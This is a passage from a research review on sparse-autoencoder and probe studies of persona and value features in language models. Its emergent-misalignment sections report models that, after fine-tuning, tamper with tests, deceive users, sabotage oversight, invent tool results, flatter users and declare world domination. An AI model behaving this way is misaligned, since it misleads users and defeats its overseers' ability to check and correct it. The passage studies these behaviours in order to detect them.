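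Muchane and colleagues trained this design on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B. One general latent responded to marriage, and its child latents responded to divorce, engagement and marriage itself. The design reconstructed activations better than ordinary dictionaries did, and in one comparison it matched an ordinary dictionary that used four times as much compute. It also had less absorption, although some child latents were hard to interpret.

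They also tested whether latents generalise across languages. They translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token. English and French versions shared about 3.8 of the eight in the hierarchical dictionary and 3.1 in the ordinary one, so more than half differed in both. The hierarchical dictionary was also more consistent for the other five language pairs.

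The design gives each child feature only one parent, which suits dog breeds better than values that apply in many contexts. Medical honesty could be a child of honesty or of medicine. If training places it under medicine, and legal honesty under law, honesty will seem to depend on context even if the model has a single direction for it. Bussmann and colleagues had a similar problem when they drew trees linking latents from dictionaries of different sizes. Some latents had several possible parents, and the diagrams kept only the most similar one.

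### When one latent is the parent of another

Researchers often identify parent latents by activation coverage, the share of a child's active tokens on which the parent is also active. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) show in *Tree SAE* that this test is too weak. A latent that is active on a large share of all tokens can count as the parent of many others without having any clear meaning, and they found one that was active on 20% of tokens. Weak, accidental activity can also produce false parents. Another latent responded mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but was slightly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so by coverage alone it counted as the parent of a latent for political words.

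Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition. They train a probe to detect when the child is active and treat the probe's direction $d_c^*$ as the child's true concept. The score for a pair is

$$S = \min(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p)$$

where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder directions of the child and the parent. Both must point towards the child's concept for the score to be high. The time latent scored well with a latent for "Monday" and badly with the political one.

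This condition is not enough by itself either. A latent for number prefixes, which is active on "Mon" and "Poly", was closer to the Monday probe than the time latent was. Coverage is still needed to check that the parent is general enough to include the child.

A Tree SAE assigns each child latent to a parent and allows the child to be active only when the parent is. Its loss sums the reconstruction errors at each level of the tree, as in a Matryoshka autoencoder. Training periodically moves dead child latents to parents that are often active or that reconstruct activations poorly.

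Cao and colleagues compared tree SAEs with Matryoshka and ordinary dictionaries on GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents in each. They counted a parent-child pair as valid if both latents were among the five closest to the child's probe direction. Tree SAEs had substantially more valid pairs than the other two designs. They performed about as well as Matryoshka dictionaries on absorption and splitting, and reconstructed the activations better. They also had many dead latents, and some pairs in their trees still failed the reconstruction condition.

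### Does the design create the parents it finds?

A general latent in a hierarchical dictionary is weak evidence for a general feature in the model, because the training objective favours general latents. Cao and colleagues' own analysis makes this clear. They consider a parent latent and a child latent that together rebuild a single child concept, and compare an ordinary loss with one that also counts the parent's error alone. If the two decoder directions are at right angles and the concept has strength 1, their formulas give these values:

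| Parent's cosine with the child concept | Child latent's cosine with it | Ordinary loss | Multi-level loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary loss is the same in all three cases, but the multi-level loss falls as the parent moves towards the child's concept. Cao and colleagues present this as an advantage because it prevents unrelated pairs. But the calculation includes no general concept, so this alignment would lower the loss even if the model had none. Tree SAEs therefore do well on the reconstruction condition partly because training pushes them towards meeting it.

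The same can happen with values. Suppose a model has three mostly separate values, one each for honest answers in medicine, law and coding, whose directions have cosines of 0.2 with one another. Suppose also that the inner dictionary already has a latent for each context and room for one more. If the contexts are equally common, the average squared error on honest texts is 0.64 when the extra latent represents medical honesty alone and 0.53 when it represents a blend of the three values. Ignoring any sparsity penalty, the blend gives a lower loss, so a researcher would find a "general honesty" latent in a model that has no such value.

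Training can produce a parent feature for unrelated children, but one direction cannot align closely with many of them. If 16 children are at right angles to one another, the highest cosine a parent can have with all of them equally is 0.25. A parent that aligns much more closely than this with that many children is evidence that they share something, although what they share might be a topic or a writing style.

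### Evidence that would count for more

*HiPACE* includes a useful control, which compares real word families in ordinary dictionaries with 500 sets whose siblings were assigned at random. The real families followed the predicted pattern more closely than any of the random sets. For values, researchers could check whether a parent fits honesty in several contexts better than it fits a random mixture of values and contexts. They could also train a dictionary of the same design on an untrained model and see whether similar parents appear. The critique of Park and colleagues did a similar test with random vectors.

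A stronger test would leave one context out of the dictionary's training data. Researchers could exclude legal texts, find a parent feature for honesty that covers medicine and coding, and check whether it predicts honest answers to legal questions. Training could not have fitted this feature to legal honesty. In the example of three separate values, a blend of medical and coding honesty would have a cosine of 0.26 with legal honesty, while a shared direction would have a cosine of 1. A failure would be harder to interpret than a success, because dictionaries can behave oddly on unfamiliar text.

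Prediction alone would not show that the model uses the parent. Researchers would also have to remove the parent's direction and measure whether legal answers become less honest. Bussmann and colleagues removed latents and found that Matryoshka dictionaries isolated concepts better than other designs, but they measured the effect on classifiers trained to read the concepts, not on what the model wrote.

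No published study appears to have applied the designs of Muchane and colleagues or Cao and colleagues to personas, values or preferences. None appears to have used the nested levels of a Matryoshka dictionary to examine whether a value is general or tied to context, either. The closest is *Many Are My Names*, which examined personas in Gemma 3 4B with dictionaries from Gemma Scope 2. These dictionaries were trained with the Matryoshka method, but the study used only one size, with about 65,000 latents, and treated the latents as one flat list.

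Matryoshka training could have affected the study's results. The study set a low activity threshold to allow for feature splitting, but the threshold may be too low for Matryoshka dictionaries, which needed only one latent per letter in the Gemma 2 test. The study also found that role-play personas share a core of latents with the model's default assistant, and a loss that favours general latents makes such sharing more likely. The key findings also held in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, so they do not depend only on the Gemma dictionaries.

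## Persona and value features found in language models

The three sarcasm latents in GPT-4o come from research on emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after further training on insecure code, also gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming. Wang and colleagues got the same result by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and used a sparse autoencoder to find what had changed inside the model.

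### From 2.1 million latents to ten

They trained the dictionary on the middle layer of the base model, the version of GPT-4o that existed before its training as a chat assistant. The training text came to about 136 billion tokens. They then applied the dictionary to the chat model, before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and narrowed down the latents in three steps:

1. Run both versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, rank all latents by how much their average activity rose, and keep the top 1,000.
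2. Steer the original model with each of these latents at a fixed strength, and keep the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
3. For each of the 40, find the highest strength that leaves at most 10% of answers incoherent, and keep the ten latents with the most control over misalignment.

Adding the direction of one of these ten latents made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better.

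Wang and colleagues call the strongest of the ten the "toxic persona" latent. In web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it activates on prompts that tell the assistant to play a character without rules. It distinguishes these prompts even from other attempts to get round a model's rules, with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests it represents a kind of character rather than rule-breaking in general. When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with it, the model answered like a comic-book villain.

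The increase in this latent's activity perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones across all the subjects in the main experiments. The increase was also an early sign of misalignment, appearing when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad and the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

The toxic persona latent that Wang and colleagues found is some of the best evidence for a shared representation of bad conduct, because its activity rose whether the bad training examples concerned health, law or cars. The dictionary was also large enough to split a general latent into narrower ones. But they tested every model on the same 44 prompts, so the subject varied only in training. When they measured activity on the fine-tuning examples instead, the latent still ranked 58th by average increase. This average covers nine datasets, so the latent could have been much more active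 in some subjects than in others.

The latent does not mark every kind of bad answer either. It showed little activity in some models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on human-written data, even though those models gave misaligned and slightly incoherent answers. The researchers think a different process was at work in those models.

### Three sarcasm latents

The three latents with the next largest effects on misalignment all concern sarcasm. In web text, one is most active on long passages of satirical bad advice, another on reports of people being sarcastic, and the third on sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. But in chats, all three are most active when a user tells the assistant to be sarcastic. Someone labelling the latents from web text would therefore find three sarcastic personas, but might find only one from chats alone.

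The overlap in chats could mean that the model has a general sarcasm feature, which the three latents divide by genre. It could also be a side effect of applying the dictionary to unfamiliar text, as with GPT-2's grammar latents on French and German.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the latents represented the same concept by comparing their decoder directions. The sarcasm latents were much more similar to one another than random latents are, and they were among the most similar of the ten. Wang and colleagues concluded that these latents are related but not equivalent.

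This result fits both unification and contextuality. Three separate traits that share some vocabulary could exceed the baseline of random directions as easily as one sarcasm direction combined with three genres, because exceeding it takes little similarity. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would first have to remove the genre component from each latent, as in the honesty example.

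The number three also depends on how the latents were selected. Three more of the ten latents have a sarcastic tone: one for descriptions of what not to do, one for understatement and one for scathing reviews. Wang and colleagues were looking for causes of misalignment, so their method would miss any sarcasm latent that has no effect on it, and the dictionary may well contain others.

Wang and colleagues used only one dictionary size, so their results cannot show whether the three latents split from a single sarcasm latent that a smaller dictionary would contain.

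### Different latents produce different misbehaviour

There is better evidence that the ten latents are not interchangeable. Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with each latent and tested it for several kinds of misbehaviour. The toxic persona latent made the model recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate. The latent for sarcasm in reported speech reduced its accuracy, and the one for sarcasm in fiction most strongly affected how often it gave absurd or satirical answers.

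The fine-tuned models differed in similar ways. Advice that was obviously bad tended to activate the latents for sarcasm in reported speech and in fiction, and models trained on it gave more absurd answers. Subtly bad advice tended to activate the understatement latent instead. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single latent, which suggests that fine-tuning changes several representations at once.

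In a smaller experiment on honesty, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating in programming tasks, where the code tampers with the tests it is supposed to pass. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more likely to deceive users and sabotage oversight. One latent that became active represents people lying to each other, and steering with it made the model more likely to invent results from tools it could not use. Steering with the toxic persona latent did not increase this form of dishonesty, though it did increase sabotage and made-up facts.

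These experiments show that the latents' directions have different effects, but not that the model has a separate value for each latent. Wang and colleagues steered with each latent at the highest strength that kept answers coherent, so some differences may come from strength rather than direction. They also grouped the results by type of misbehaviour, not by context, so they did not test whether sarcasm in fiction is separate from sarcasm in advice.

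### Similar latents in four open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the analysis on four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers and another on good answers in the same field. Comparing the two copies excludes changes that come from the subject alone. The copies trained on harmful answers gave misaligned answers to 17% to 35% of general questions, while the copies trained on good answers almost never did.

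Latents for jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's rules), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active in all four models. Latents for refusals, empathy, responses to people in crisis and the assistant's identity became less active. However, most of the latents with large changes were unrelated to values and responded to things like the structure of a conversation.

Vetter and colleagues formed these categories when they sorted short written explanations of each latent by hand, and they were also looking for categories that earlier studies had reported. The agreement between models is therefore looser than a match between directions. A label such as "sarcasm" could cover one latent in one model and several in another.

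As a stricter test, Vetter and colleagues steered models with 126 latents whose explanations seemed relevant, and found that 25 could make an aligned model misaligned. As a control, they steered three of the models with random latents from the same lists of latents that had changed a lot, and these almost never made the models misaligned. The strongest latent, in Gemma 3, resembles GPT-4o's toxic persona latent. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning.

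Gemma 2 had no single dominant latent of this kind. Its three strongest latents produced different forms of misalignment in response to the same prompt: declarations of world domination, strict rules about how men and women should behave, and calls for mass mobilisation. Most of the latents that caused misalignment in the four models shared the theme of pursuing power and control, with ethics as an obstacle. As with sarcasm, it is unclear whether this theme is one value or several related ones.

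A latent that can cause misalignment may not be the one responsible for it in a fine-tuned model. Vetter and colleagues tested this by subtracting latents from the misaligned models. Subtracting Gemma 2's world-domination latent reduced misaligned answers to about 1%. Subtracting the gender-roles latent, which had caused misalignment most strongly in that model, did not reduce them across the three fields. How much a latent changed during fine-tuning did not predict the effect of subtracting it either.

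They also looked at which texts activate these latents, using a million web documents spread evenly over 24 topics. The top documents for latents related to villains and domination came from a few topics. The top documents for sarcasm latents varied widely in topic and genre. For some latents, no topic made up more than 10% of the top documents, compared with about 4% per topic in an even spread.

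Sarcasm latents therefore appear fairly general in these models, while in GPT-4o they divide by genre. Vetter and colleagues used dictionaries with about 131,000 latents for three of the models and 262,000 for Gemma 3, and the GPT-4o dictionary was at least eight times as large. Feature splitting would produce this difference in generality, but so could differences in the models, training texts and ways of describing latents. Vetter and colleagues used only one dictionary size for each model, so their results cannot separate these explanations.

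### Traits that no single latent matches

In the studies so far, researchers started from latents and asked what they do. Others start from a trait and look for a matching latent. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this kind of work. Researchers compute one by prompting a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and then to avoid it. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two sets of answers, so it requires no dictionary.

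Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared three persona vectors with the 131,072 latents of a crosscoder for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once. It takes both models' activations on the same text, computes a single list of latent strengths, and rebuilds both activations from that list. Each latent therefore has a decoder direction in each model. Their version also reserves some latents for each model alone.

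None of the latents came close to matching a persona vector in Llama:

| Persona vector | Highest cosine with any latent | Description of that latent |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 0.380 | first-person, emotional language involving narcissistic people |
| Evil | 0.354 | torture, sexual violence and sadism |
| Hallucinating | 0.259 | formal, professional or technical writing |

These cosines are far above chance, since the best match among 131,072 random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activations would have a cosine of about 0.07. But a cosine of 0.380 means the latent accounts for only about 14% of the persona vector's squared length. Jiralerspong and Bricken conclude that several latents together make up each persona. Besides sadism, the evil vector was similar to latents for manipulation, attempts to bypass safety rules, and fraud. If its ten closest latents were at right angles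 to one another, they would account for about 73% of the vector's squared length. The true share is probably lower, since latents for such similar subjects are likely to overlap.

A further experiment supports the idea that sycophancy is a combination of latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken took the ten shared latents closest to Llama's sycophancy vector and averaged their directions in Qwen, giving more weight to the closest ones. Steering Qwen with this average made it flatter users much as the original vector did in Llama. Ten latents were enough to transfer the trait between the models, although no single one matched it well.

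A low cosine can mean that the trait has several parts, that the persona vector includes other things, or that the dictionary has divided the trait, so the result does not mean that sycophancy consists of ten values. A persona vector contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of answers, including tone and subject matter. Evil answers probably mention violence more often than harmless ones, so the vector would contain a violence component even if the model had a single direction for harmful intent. The crosscoder might also have split a general sycophancy latent that a smaller dictionary would keep whole.

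### A general latent beside narrower ones

Jiralerspong and Bricken also trained crosscoders that reserved different numbers of latents for each model, which comes close to following a value-related latent across dictionary sizes. One latent found only in Qwen represents alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Steering towards it made Qwen's answers about China read like propaganda, while steering away from it led Qwen to discuss subjects it had previously refused, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Other latents concerned narrower political subjects.

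| Latents reserved for each model | Training runs | Runs with the party-alignment latent | Hong Kong | Taiwan | "Debt-trap" lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 1,300 (1%) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 3,900 (3%) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| about 6,600 (5%) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The narrow latents appeared mainly when Qwen had more latents of its own, as expected with feature splitting. But the general latent was present in every run, including those with narrow latents. This looks more like the results of Peng and colleagues, in which many general latents persisted as dictionaries grew, than like a complete split.

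In one run, the general latent affected Qwen's answer about democracy in Hong Kong, even though the same crosscoder had a separate Hong Kong latent. Qwen normally repeated the government's position, but after Jiralerspong and Bricken steered away from the general latent, it described restrictions on candidates and the prosecution of critics. Steering towards a narrow latent made Qwen bring up that latent's subject unprompted, but steering away from it had no clear effect. The narrow latents may therefore represent political topics more than separate loyalties.

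One limitation is that the crosscoder's total size stayed the same, and only the division between shared and reserved latents changed. Another is that the smaller reserved sets each had one training run, and even at 5% the narrow latents appeared with some random seeds and not others. Jiralerspong and Bricken also matched latents between runs by their descriptions. The general latent's description was about Chinese government control in one run and about authoritarian, especially communist, governments in another, so it is a judgement call whether these are the same latent.

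Ordinary dictionaries of several sizes would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could look for Vetter and colleagues' sarcasm and world-domination latents in smaller and larger Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same layer.

Claude 3 Sonnet would be another good model for testing whether value latents split. Templeton and colleagues found latents for sycophancy, deception and power-seeking in it, and changing their strength altered the model's answers. The comparison of three dictionary sizes that showed the San Francisco latent splitting could be repeated for sycophancy. The result would need careful interpretation, because Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into the existence of such latents. Knowing about lies, being able to lie and lying are three different things, and a sycophancy latent might represent flattery as a subject rather than a tendency to flatter.

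### Averaging over a whole turn

Persona traits usually extend over a whole answer, but a standard sparse autoencoder analyses one token at a time. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) average the activations over each turn (one message from the user or the assistant) and train the autoencoder on these averages. They compare the result with a per-token autoencoder. Both are for Qwen2.5 7B and have 32,768 latents, with an average of 128 active at a time.

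Averaging shrinks anything that varies from token to token but keeps a trait that is present throughout the answer at full strength. For example, if each of 100 tokens adds an unrelated detail of length 1, the average of those details has a length of about 0.1.

In one example, the model wrongly states that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The per-token dictionary had active latents for digits and arithmetic, and the turn-averaged dictionary also had active latents for incorrect answers. In a larger test, a language model compared lists of active latents from the two dictionaries and chose the turn-averaged list as the fuller description of a turn in 88% of comparisons. Per-token latents were better for telling texts apart because they picked up distinctive words.

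To find latents for personas, Der and colleagues prompted the model to show a trait and to avoid it, as in the persona vector method. They ranked latents by the ratio of their average activity in the two sets of answers. The top three in each dictionary were:

| Trait | Turn-averaged dictionary | Per-token dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Evil | insulting speech; role-play as an evil character; instructions for harming people | three latents for jailbroken AI characters |
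| Sycophancy | friendly farewells; praise at work; motivational messages | jailbroken AI; encouraging phrases; quotation marks before polite phrases |
| Hallucination | declining to predict the future; news about conflict and crime; uncertainty about the model's own training | linking words in invented stories; jailbroken AI; multilingual technical prose |

Both columns use the same model and the same number of latents. Only the unit of text differs, yet the parts of each trait are different, so dictionary size is not the only choice that affects how many pieces a value seems to have. Der and colleagues did not measure which dictionary describes personas better, and some of the matches are clearly noise, such as the match between hallucination and declining to predict the future, which is close to its opposite.

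In each dictionary, a single latent for jailbroken AI ranked among the top ten for all three traits. This could mean that the model represents evil, flattery and invention partly in the same way, as departures from its usual character. Or the latent might be responding to the instructions, since the model was instructed to behave badly in the prompts for all three traits.

The ranking method may also make traits look more fragmented than they are. Der and colleagues removed every latent that was active on more than 20% of turns, because such latents tend to be generic. This would also remove a latent for a value that applies in most conversations, such as helpfulness or honesty. The lists could then contain only the narrower parts of a trait, even if the dictionary had a general latent for it.

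Averaging over a turn does not prevent splitting by subject, because the subject usually lasts for the whole turn. If an answer is both honest and medical, both directions remain after averaging, and the training objective can still merge them into one latent. The turn-averaged dictionary shows signs of this, as its latents for factual errors include separate ones for number puzzles, mathematical facts and chemistry.

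### Persona vectors during pretraining

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) computed persona vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 of the public pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, an open model. Early checkpoints cannot follow instructions to play a role, so the prompts described a character called Alex and asked what Alex would do.

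The vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have appeared earlier, since the method only works once a model can write coherent text. Vectors from these early stages could still steer the finished chat model towards the same traits, so later training had not replaced the original directions with unrelated ones.

The cosine between the earliest vectors and those from the end of pretraining was nevertheless only about 0.3, which corresponds to 9% of the squared length. This cosine is lower than the one for the best match between a latent and the sycophancy vector in Llama. Two directions can therefore have a low cosine and still push a model towards the same behaviour, which weakens any argument that two latents must represent different values because their directions differ.

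Moskvoretskii and colleagues also report that the vectors captured different facets of a persona as pretraining went on, and that different ways of prompting for the trait brought out different facets. All the prompting methods they tried gave vectors that could steer the model. Finding a persona vector doesn't require choosing a dictionary size, but the choice of prompts still affects which part of a trait the vector represents.

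These results also bear on whether bad traits share a single representation. The four traits developed at different speeds: the steering effect of evil levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. In later training, steering towards impoliteness became less effective after the model learned from example conversations, but steering towards evil and sycophancy did so only in the next stage, when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. A single direction for bad conduct would not explain these differences, though the traits could still share part of their representation.

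## Probes and steering as a check on the dictionary

When a dictionary has split honesty into separate features for different contexts, researchers can still look for a general honesty direction with a probe, which doesn't require choosing a dictionary size. But, as with persona vectors, the direction they find depends on the examples they choose. A probe trained only on medical answers may pick up something specific to medicine, while a probe trained on several contexts favours a direction that works in all of them.

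### Transfer and pooling

The simplest probe direction is the difference between the means of two sets of activations, as in a persona vector. In the earlier example of a model with one honesty direction $v$, this difference is exactly $v$ in every context, although the six-latent dictionary has no latent for $v$. In the model with three unrelated values, it is $v_1$ for medical answers and $v_2$ for legal answers.

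Researchers can tell these models apart by training a probe in one context and testing it in another. A probe trained on medical answers classifies legal answers perfectly if the model has one honesty direction, and no better than chance if it has three. Training a probe on all the contexts together hides this difference. In the model with three directions, such a probe learns the average of $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, which scores every honest answer 1/3 and every other answer 0. The probe is therefore perfectly accurate in every context, even though the contexts share no honesty direction.

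Failed transfer is not conclusive either. Suppose honesty in each context combines a weak shared direction with a strong specific one, such as $0.3v + v_1$ in medicine. The medical probe then gives honest medical answers a score of 1.09 and honest legal answers only 0.09, which ordinary variation between texts could easily hide. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes another cause of failure. Under superposition, a linear probe can learn a shortcut from the combinations of features in its training data, and the shortcut fails on new combinations.

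Probes can find properties that no single latent captures. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe on a physics model predicted one kind of measurement error with an AUROC of 0.925 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but no individual latent passed the validation tests for it. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that a concept in a language model typically spreads over many latents. Across 17 concepts, the cosine between a concept's direction and its closest Gemma Scope latent ranged from 0.51 to 0.84, so that latent accounted for 26% to 71% of the direction's squared length.

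Some of a dictionary's tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance, so searching for the best ones also carries a risk that a probe on raw activations avoids. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes classifiers built on selected latents that stayed accurate even when core parts of the autoencoder kept their random starting values.

### One preference direction, several personas

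Gilg and colleagues used transfer to test whether personas share a representation of what is preferable. They gave Gemma 3 27B pairs of tasks, let it choose which to complete, and converted its choices into a utility for each task, a number measuring how much the model favours it. They then trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the activation at the end of the task prompt, and called the probe's direction the preference vector.

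The probe was trained only on the model's default assistant persona. Its predictions correlated at 0.87 with the utilities of new tasks, and at 0.83 when the tasks came from topics missing from its training data.

The hardest test used a persona that the prompt described as enjoying cruelty for its own sake. This evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's, so a probe that only predicted what the assistant would like should have had a similar correlation with them. When the probe was applied to activations from the evil persona, its predictions had a correlation of +0.243 with that persona's utilities. Gilg and colleagues repeated the test with probes trained on each of seven personas. In all 42 pairings, the probe did better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would predict.

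A correlation of 0.243 is still low, and accounts for only about 6% of the variance in the evil persona's utilities. The steering results are stronger. Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. Across six personas other than the default assistant, the chance of choosing a task rose from about 5% with full steering against it to about 95% with full steering towards it. Steering could even make the evil persona choose harmless tasks, so the vector does not simply increase obedience to the persona prompt.

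These results suggest that the two personas have different values but partly share a representation that marks options as favourable. On open-ended questions, the same vector made the evil persona more evil, while the assistant's evilness stayed at the bottom of the scale.

The sharing is also incomplete. When Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on one persona and applied it to another, its predictions correlated on average at 0.67 with the preferences of the persona it was trained on and only 0.43 with those of the persona it was applied to. They also found no clear preference profile beneath all the personas. One theory holds that all personas are masks worn by a single underlying agent. If that agent resembled the assistant, the probes' errors should lean towards the assistant's preferences. But after accounting for the two personas in each test, the predictions resembled the mathematician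 persona's preferences slightly more than the assistant's, and two other personas came close.

With the number of training tasks fixed at 2,000, training the probe on four personas instead of one raised its average correlation on personas left out of training from 0.49 to 0.71. Because the test personas were new to the probe, this is better evidence of sharing than a pooled probe's accuracy on its training personas would be.

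Transfer nearly vanished when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 122B to be a sadist. The correlations between probes and preferences were −0.10 in one direction and +0.05 in the other. But in Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the ordinary chat model beat the baseline for all eleven fine-tuned characters. The difference could come from the model, its size or the kind of fine-tuning.

Even within the assistant persona, a second direction besides the preference vector predicts choices. Gilg and colleagues found it by removing the preference vector from the activations and training a new probe on what remained. The new probe was almost as accurate on familiar topics but failed on new ones, so the preference vector holds most of what generalises across topics. Yet the second direction predicted the preferences of other personas nearly as well as the preference vector did, with a median correlation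 of 0.55 compared with 0.58. Preferences that change with the persona therefore occupy at least two dimensions.

### General and specific directions for truth

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied a property closer to honesty. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to separate true statements from false ones in five domains: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They also tested two forms of lying. In sycophantic lying, the model drops its own answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt tells the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement goes against what the user expects.

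Probes trained on any one of the five domains worked well on the other four but scored only about 0.55 on the two forms of lying. A probe trained on all the data together did well on all five domains and both forms of lying. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has a general truth direction, which probes trained on a single domain fail to find.

The evidence is better for the five domains than for lying. A probe trained only on definitions cannot classify ethical statements unless the two have something in common. For sycophantic lying, the main evidence is the pooled probe, which could be a blend of separate directions, as in the model with three unrelated values. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

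To separate general directions from specific ones, they developed a procedure called stratified INLP (iterative nullspace projection):

1. Train a probe on all domains together, remove its direction from the activations, and train another on what remains. Repeat this to collect several general directions at right angles to one another.
2. Do the same for smaller groups of domains, to find and remove directions that only those groups share.
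3. Train probes on each domain separately, using what is left.

The first general direction was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain. The directions from the last step were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in the others. The same model therefore contains both general and specific directions.

In another experiment, Ying and colleagues found directions between these extremes. They erased all the information that a linear probe could use to judge one type of truth, then retrained the probes for the other types. The retrained probes were still perfect on their own type, but they transferred to some of the remaining types and failed completely on others. Different types of truth therefore share different sets of directions.

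This fits the picture of a general value with more specific versions below it, but it does not give a count. The researchers extracted five directions for all domains, three and then six for smaller groups, and four for each single domain. They stopped at each level when little shared information seemed to remain, so the totals depend partly on the cutoff they chose.

Further training can also change how much is shared between types of truth. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes for the other types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version and 0.62 in the chat version.

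### Why low cosines can mislead

The preference probes for Gemma's seven personas had an average cosine of only 0.09 with one another, although they transferred between personas. Ying and colleagues explain how this can happen. Activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a probe's weights in the quiet directions have almost no effect on its predictions. An ordinary cosine counts all directions equally. They therefore weight each direction by its variance:

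$$\cos_\Sigma(a, b) = \frac{a^\top \Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma\, a}\,\sqrt{b^\top \Sigma\, b}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Suppose the activations have two dimensions, with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their weighted cosine is 0.83, because they have the same weight in the dimension with far more variance. Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, which misleadingly suggests that they are nearly opposites.

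In Ying and colleagues' data, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A low ordinary cosine between two probes is therefore weak evidence that a model has two values. The ordinary cosine should be less misleading for decoder directions, which reconstruct the activations and so tend to lie where activations vary.

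### Steering with truth directions

Steering gave a less expected result. Ying and colleagues took 1,024 factual questions, paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, and measured the ratio of the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B assigned to the correct and wrong answers. Steering with domain-specific directions raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small. The odds of the correct answer rose by about 5% with the domain-specific directions and fell by about 7% with the general one.

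The difference may be because all the test questions were about facts, which suits directions learned from facts, whereas the general direction also includes a component for sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did more harm than the general one. Ying and colleagues also suggest that the model may use only the specific directions, and that the general one may be a blend that a probe can detect but the model doesn't use. To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to steer with the general direction in several domains and see whether it helps in any.

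### Is sycophancy one trait?

Several groups have asked whether sycophancy has one representation or several, and their answers differ. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared agreement with a user's false claim, agreement with a true claim, and flattery. They used only questions that the model could answer correctly when the user stated no opinion.

In Qwen3 30B, the directions for the two forms of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of 0.99, but by layer 25 the cosine had fallen to 0.07. Someone who studied only an early layer would therefore find one kind of agreement instead of the two found at layer 25. The direction for flattery had a cosine below 0.2 with both agreement directions throughout the model.

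The three behaviours also responded separately to steering. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, and changed the rates of the other two behaviours by about 1 point at most. The separation was weaker on harder questions about common misconceptions.

Other researchers have nevertheless steered sycophancy with a single vector. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a vector computed from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behaviour in the mixture, so steering with it can change all of those behaviours at once. Successful steering with one vector is therefore poor evidence that sycophancy is a single trait.

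Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied conversations in which the user pushes back after the model disagrees or stays neutral. They compared giving in on a question of fact with giving in on a matter of opinion. The results depended on the model:

| | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the factual and opinion steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |
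| AUROC of the factual probe on facts / on opinions | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.61 |
| AUROC of the opinion probe on opinions / on facts | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.70 |
| AUROC of a pooled probe on facts / on opinions | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.92 / 0.92 |

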